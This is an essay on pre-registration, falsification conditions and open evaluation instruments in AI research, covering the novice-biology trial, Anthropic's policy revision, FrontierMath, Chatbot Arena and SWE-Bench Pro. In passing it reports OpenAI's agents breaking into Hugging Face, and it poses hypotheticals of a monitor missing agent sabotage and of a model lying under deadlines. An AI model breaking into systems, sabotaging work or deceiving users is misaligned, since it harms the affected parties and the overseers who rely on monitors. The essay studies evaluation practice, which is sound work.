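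Meta's researchers also pushed the team to finish the papers on users' feeds first, and they expected those experiments to find no large effects, Wagner says in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. He notes that one could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. A pre-registration could prevent this by committing the team to publish all the main papers on the same day.

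The plan also didn't restrict what the company said about the results. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that the platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarisation. *The Politics of Social Media Research*, in Tech Policy Press, describes how the academics disagreed with the company's interpretation. An experiment that changes one person's feed for a few months can't show what years of Facebook have done to a whole country, because that person's friends, newspapers and politicians have all been using it too.

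In 2024, researchers led by Chhandak Bagchi raised a different problem in a letter to *Science*. Around the election, Meta had introduced emergency measures that temporarily changed its algorithm and reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The team testing the time-ordered feed had found that it showed people more untrustworthy content than Meta's algorithm did, but the emergency measures were in place for part of the experiment. The registered comparison was still valid for the months it covered, but it could mislead anyone who applied it to Facebook in an ordinary year.

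In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger considers the project the height of this kind of research but argues that platforms change too quickly for others to replicate such studies.

### AI help for laboratory novices

A more recent trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models help beginners do the laboratory work needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone on harmless versions of the tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other half could use the internet but not AI.

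The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues had registered this outcome before the participants began. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a significant difference. Researchers who wanted to raise the alarm could have led with this more striking result, but Hong and colleagues put the main outcome first. They also labelled their pooled estimate, about 1.4 times as much success on a typical task with AI, as an analysis devised afterwards.

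They also reported their deviations from the plan. They replaced the planned statistical test with one designed for small numbers, because too few participants finished for the original test to be suitable. They also cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had been given too little material to reach that figure. They made both changes before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen either change to favour one group.

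But the trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. If the researchers had set a twofold increase as their margin, they could not have ruled it out. Hong and colleagues call the study underpowered and warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

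The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, funded the trial with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum was the largest funder with an interest in the result, and a reassuring result would suit it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers say the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. They also thank employees of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for help designing and running the study.

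The paper mentions all of this but declares no competing interests, so a reader who looked only at the declaration would miss the industry money. The board's role is more worrying, because publishing a plan doesn't guarantee that the results will be published if funders help make that decision. There was a legitimate reason to have a board, since a paper about making viruses could help someone dangerous, but biosecurity experts without ties to the funders could have decided whether to publish.

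The registration can't show what would have happened if AI had helped a great deal, but outsiders would have known from it that a trial existed and could have asked for the result.

### When a prediction fails

A researcher can accept that a prediction failed and still keep the theory behind it. This happened even under the very strict rules of Cogitate, a seven-year project on theories of consciousness.

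The project tested two rival theories. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, links consciousness to the broadcast of information across much of the brain. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed, locates it mainly in well-connected regions towards the back of the brain. Supporters of each theory designed the experiments with neutral researchers and registered in advance what each theory predicted and how they would interpret the results.

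The team then showed pictures to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with three methods. The results, published in *Nature* in April 2025, went against predictions of both theories. Tononi's theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while a person saw a picture, but the team did not find this. Dehaene's theory predicted a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing.

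Nobody gave up their theory. Tononi's side counted two of its three main predictions as successes, accepted that the third had failed, and maintained that the results supported its theory overall. That response isn't absurd, because a theory's predictions always depend on other assumptions, such as what the recording equipment can detect, and any of these might be wrong.

Registration still prevented Tononi's side from claiming that synchrony had never mattered, because that side had named synchrony as a test. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium thanks Dehaene and Tononi for trusting others to test their ideas. Few developers have let their critics design a test of their safety claims in this way.

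An AI developer could make the same defence if it registered its predictions without specifying how to interpret a mixed result. Suppose it claims that its monitoring system catches sabotage by AI agents, and predicts success on three tests. The system passes two but misses half the sabotage attempts in the third. The developer could call this broad support for its claim, even if a critic considers it a failure. They could avoid this dispute by agreeing beforehand that the developer will withdraw the claim if the system fails any test, or that they will judge the claim by the third test alone.

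### What a plan can't anticipate

Much of the most useful safety research starts without a hypothesis. Investigators discovered that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by reading the logs, noticing odd behaviour and following it up. Nobody could have pre-registered that discovery, and investigators limited to questions written in advance would have missed most of what mattered.

The usual answer is to label such work as exploratory and then test its findings on new data. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts and notices that a model lies more often when users mention a deadline. This pattern may be due to chance, since she could have noticed any of hundreds of patterns. She can register that hypothesis and test it on 1,000 new transcripts. This works less well for a rare event, because there may be no second case to test, and waiting for one could be dangerous.

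Developers also release new AI models faster than researchers can finish trials. During the novice trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants received both. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced those models too. Keeping the original models throughout would have given a clearer result, but about models that were going out of date. Adding new ones was more realistic but makes it harder to tell which models the result describes. A plan should at least specify whether researchers will add new models during the trial and require them to report results separately for each version.

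Vague wording lets an author decide after seeing the results whether a falsification condition has been met. For example, "We will reconsider if we find significant evidence of serious harm" doesn't define "significant", "serious" or "reconsider". A simple check is to give the condition and some invented results to two strangers. If they disagree about whether the results meet it, the condition needs rewriting before the study begins.

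### Anthropic's pause pledge

A clear condition is still weak if its author can change it. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. This resembled a falsification condition, because Anthropic had named in advance the findings that would require a pause.

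Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was never as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy, in 2024, widened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Williams and Freund, it also worried that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model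 had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be so damaging to the company.

The complaint about ambiguity has merit. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high. A laboratory trial supported by the company didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had arrived before the trial ended. A confidence interval that includes both zero and the margin presents the same problem. The sample condition deals with it by stating in advance that an unclear result counts against the claim of safety. Anthropic says it did much the same in practice, by adding the safeguards whenever it was unsure. It could have written that rule into the policy and kept the thresholds.

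The timing of one change is harder to defend. The old policy set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The new policy also dropped the promise to argue formally, once a model reached the old threshold, that the risks were under control. Researchers in the novice trial also relaxed a threshold late in the process, but they didn't know which group would benefit, whereas Anthropic knew which model was approaching the old threshold.

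That doesn't show Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. But outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned the threshold was badly defined or because it found it inconvenient.

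Critics were angriest about the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting such commitments from any developer. In a second article on the policy, he argues that people had relied on the old promises in important decisions, and that the new policy depends on trust because the company can change it at any time. Williams and Freund were also troubled at first but came to see the revision more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow.

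Instead of the pledge, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it grades itself. Its public record of the goals works rather like a registry. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal set in February, which was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. The target date was January 1, 2027, and on October 19, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed the goal on October 6. Readers can check whether the achievement matches the wording, though the company made the comparison itself.

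A company could still correct bad thresholds while remaining bound by good ones if it applied changes only to models whose training has not yet begun, announced them 90 days ahead and gave an outside body a veto. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A veto over new thresholds would be a natural addition to these powers.

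Anthropic was still willing to slow down after dropping the pledge. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on November 30 the company delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, so investors did not punish it for the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

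Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic alone would judge that progress, and the reported terms include no test that the model or its security must pass. It could still publish such a test before January, while it doesn't yet know the result.

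## Open instruments and replication

If Anthropic published such a test, outsiders could verify the result only by running the test themselves. They would need the whole instrument, meaning everything that produces the measurement, not just the questions.

### What another team needs

An evaluation has at least seven parts, and a team that has to guess at any of them may get a different result.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
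|---|---|
| Questions and reference answers | Nobody notices that the answer key is wrong |
| Full prompt, with time and length limits | One team lets the model think for longer than the other |
| Exact model version and settings | The developer tests a more powerful version than the one it sells |
| Harness, the software that passes questions to the model, stores its notes and runs its tools | One team's model remembers its earlier work and the other's forgets it |
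| Scoring code | A program rejects correct answers that it didn't expect |
| Raw transcripts | Readers can't tell whether the model solved a problem or looked up the answer |
| Number of runs, including discarded ones | The team reports its luckiest run |

*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* is the current version of Epoch AI's very hard mathematics test. Its prompt allows a model up to a million tokens per problem and requires it to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. A team that used the same problems but allowed only 100,000 tokens would be giving a harder test.

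Models also don't give the same answers every time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the test's 48 hardest problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run but eight different ones (17%) across the two, so a developer could truthfully advertise either percentage.

Transcripts help explain a surprising success. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The answer counted, but it may be stronger evidence of the model's ability to search than of its ability to do mathematics.

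### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
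|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. This affected the results more than how hard the model reasoned. Settings still matter a great deal with the standard harness, where a result labeled only "GPT-6 Astra, standard harness" could be anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7%.

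OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. The company has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable because customers can use these features. ARC Prize confirmed with Astra that the features make a large difference. It regards the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies and the adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its maker's tools. It now reports both scores, with labels.

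The scores soon circulated without their labels. The higher score appears in the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and a popular comparison set it against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, though TNW had printed the same comparison without that caveat. A like-for-like comparison would have been 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement.

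ARC Prize has published its testing software, so another team with enough money could repeat the work on the public games. Each run in the table cost between $17,332 and $49,791, and repeating the best standard run five times to see how much the score varies would cost about $130,000.

### Keeping questions secret without asking for blind trust

If an evaluator published all seven parts, anyone could repeat the test, but developers could also train on it. They may do so by accident, because they train models on huge amounts of text from the web. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions in a 100-question test, and its training data contained the answers to 20 of them. It will get those 20 right, plus about 40 of the other 80, and score about 60% instead of 50%. Partly for this reason, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had published in 2024, as it explained in *Why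 SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Other tests are dangerous to publish. To test whether a model can help somebody make a virus, an evaluator needs an answer key, and a good answer key is also a set of instructions for making the virus.

The usual compromise is a held-out set of questions that the evaluator keeps from developers. The evaluator can publish a few samples so that outsiders can judge the style and difficulty. But it has to send the secret questions to the model, which normally runs on the developer's computers, so a developer that logs what users type could read them. Evaluators can ask for a service that keeps no records, but they can't easily check that the developer honours the request.

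A trusted third party can also rerun a developer's test and publish its own score. Readers then depend on the third party's honesty and competence, which is an improvement if it has less at stake than the developer. Having two organisations run the test separately would be better, because a bug in one organisation's software would make their scores differ. Fewer organisations are suitable for running hazardous tests, and a government institute with secure premises is probably the safest option.

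Delayed release suits questions that are secret only to keep them out of training data. An evaluator with 300 questions could publish 100 each year, along with the transcripts, and write 100 new ones. Outsiders could always examine a recent third of the test. But they would find mistakes late, and by then the developer might have withdrawn the model, so nobody could retest it.

During the delay, the evaluator could quietly change a question or the scoring. It can prove that it hasn't by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to work backwards from a hash to a file with unpredictable contents. The procedure has four steps:

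1. Before testing any model, the evaluator puts the questions, answers, prompts and scoring code in one file and adds a long random number. Without the random number, someone could guess the contents of a short file and check each guess against the hash.
2. It calculates the hash and publishes it in a dated archive, perhaps as part of a pre-registration.
3. It tests the models and publishes their scores.
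4. When it releases the file, anyone can calculate the hash again and compare it with the published one.

If a released test file matches a hash the evaluator published earlier, the evaluator had that exact file when it published the hash. The questions may still be bad, and the evaluator may have shown them to a developer. The evaluator could also publish hashes for five versions of a test and later reveal only the version whose results it liked, so it should register one hash per study. If it finds a mistake, it can publish a second hash for the corrected file and eventually release both files. Hashing each question separately would let it reveal one disputed question without exposing the rest.

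### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. This was Epoch's first public mention of OpenAI's involvement.

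In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to that line. Epoch AI soon said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. The rivals that o3 had beaten had therefore been tested on problems owned by OpenAI. According to Epoch, OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

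The contract also barred Epoch AI from revealing who was paying without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Even in December, Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew none of this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or store them in online editors. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Replying to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said his colleagues had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was paying, and had not said which one. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI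 but not from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, so Epoch was responsible for not telling all of them, as it acknowledged.

Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several commenters wanted that in writing, and one contributor doubted that anybody could check it. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. If it tries ten versions of a model on the problems and develops the one that scores best, the test has guided its work. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", but outsiders cannot confirm this.

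The held-out set was meant to settle such doubts, but it wasn't ready. Besiroglu had described it as if it existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that his team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested the public version and measured about 10%. OpenAI had probably reached 25% with a version that used more computing power, and Epoch had since enlarged the set of problems. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but a customer who expected the public model to reach 25% would have been disappointed.

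Epoch AI later published exactly what OpenAI could see. The next table shows the situation before the June 2026 corrections, along with the scores Epoch reported for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
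| Score on the held-out set | 42% | 55% |

The ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 could be due to chance. But with only 53 solutions held out, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points, so a large benefit from access is also possible. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. So did its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The obvious explanation is that the held-out problems in Tier 4 are easier.

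If so, comparing one model's scores on the two sets is a poor test for cheating. A better test would include a competitor's model, whose maker has seen neither set. If Anthropic's model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems than on the ones OpenAI owned, that would mean the held-out problems are easier. If it scored 50 points higher, OpenAI's model would be doing suspiciously well on the problems OpenAI owned.

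In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version, released on June 12, Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The errors had remained for up to 19 months, probably partly because the problems were secret and almost no one except Epoch, its contributors and OpenAI could check them. Models' scores rose after the corrections, but their rankings barely changed, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

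OpenAI still has what Epoch AI calls "exclusive access to a subset" of the corrected version. The public can see 12 of the 338 problems, along with the prompt, the code and logs of models' attempts. Anthropic's Fable 5 led when Epoch released the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, despite OpenAI's privileged access. In September, OpenAI claimed 98% on Tier 4 for Astra, which would be 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Access can't explain much of a score that high, because it would require solving nearly all of the problems that OpenAI had never seen.

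Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a later collection of unsolved problems, for which Epoch changed its terms. Companies can all pay to use the programs that check solutions on the same terms, and none can buy exclusive access. Epoch still sells evaluations to developers. In a note in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, it states that it was paid for the work and kept full editorial control.

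### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no set list of questions that could leak, because visitors write their own. They read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into scores on a chess-style scale, where a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these contests. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in one month before releasing Llama 4. A developer could publish the score of its best version and withhold the others.

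This can raise a score even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each have a true score of 1,300, and the Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the highest measured score will be about 1,320. With three versions, the limit Singh and colleagues suggest, the average excess would be 8.5 points.

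LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the true boost is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is consistent with the same arithmetic if the standard error is about 5 points, since the highest of 50 draws is about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. But the reply also gives margins of roughly 20 and 27 points for two scores of one model. If those are 95% margins, the standard errors are about 10 and 14. The boost shrinks as the number of votes grows, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

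LMArena also argues, correctly, that the boost fades as visitors keep voting, but it fades slowly if the old votes still count. If a model's first 2,000 votes overrated it by 20 points and its next 2,000 were accurate, its combined score would still be about 10 points too high. Yet LMArena promised to stop labelling such a score "provisional" after 2,000 fresh votes. It could remove the boost entirely by counting only votes cast after the developer had chosen its model.

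Leaderboards have good reason to allow private tests, because versions of a model do differ, as the Arena points out, and a good leaderboard should help developers find their best one. But the published score should be based on separate votes from those used to choose that version.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. The Arena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, where most of the study's authors work. Singh and colleagues say Cohere began private testing only to measure its effects, after learning in late 2024 that other companies did it. Even a policy open to every developer favours companies that know about it and can afford to build 27 versions.

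Part of the dispute is only about definitions. The Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count a model as fully open source only if its developer releases more than the trained model itself. They estimate that such models received 8.9% of the Arena's data and that "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, received another 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to the Arena's figure.

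They also trained a model on Arena data, which raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests that developers who receive more of the data can tailor their models to the leaderboard. The Arena answers that the related test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The objection is reasonable, and neither side has settled it.

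Cohere competes with the companies whose scores the study calls into question. Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them had submitted models to the Arena and that their frustration with it prompted the study. The Arena has a conflict of interest too, because it needs large developers to keep submitting their models. Readers can check the best-of-27 calculation without deciding whose conflict is worse, but only the Arena can publish the scores of the versions that developers dropped.

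### SWE-Bench Pro

The training-data company Scale AI publishes SWE-Bench Pro, a test of whether models can improve real software. Each task comes from the history of an existing project. The model writes a change, and hidden tests check whether the new feature works and the old ones still do.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, but by July it no longer did. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

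An automated filter screened the tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Some of the hidden tests fail good solutions because they require details that aren't in the instructions, while others check too little and pass incomplete solutions.

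The pass rate itself suggests that the second kind of fault matters. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks passes 587 of them. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those solutions may have been good, but a pass on a broken task is weak evidence that a model can program.

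A weakness of the audit is that the engineers reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged, and probably knew that these tasks were already suspected of being faulty. OpenAI asked them to form a view before reading the filter's analysis, which helps. It could also have mixed in 100 unflagged tasks without telling them. If the engineers had judged 20 of those faulty, it would have meant that either the filter was missing many faults or the engineers were too strict.

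Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Scale AI sells coding tasks that developers use for training, and a respected coding benchmark advertises its skill at producing them. Meta, which owns part of Scale AI, competes with OpenAI. OpenAI sells Codex, a coding assistant, and used agents built on it for the audit. A developer also gains by discrediting any test on which its rivals do better. In OpenAI's favour, it had been just as hard on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and had to retract advice it had given only five months earlier. Since the tasks are public, Scale AI or anyone else could check OpenAI's verdicts one at a time if they had the list of them.

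The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reran GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro with OpenAI's Codex software and reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS found several faults in its own testing framework and shared the fixes, together with its copy of the tasks and a description of its hardware. The matching scores are good evidence that OpenAI reported its results accurately, but no evidence that the tasks were sound, because both teams used the same hidden tests and would have reproduced any mistakes in them.
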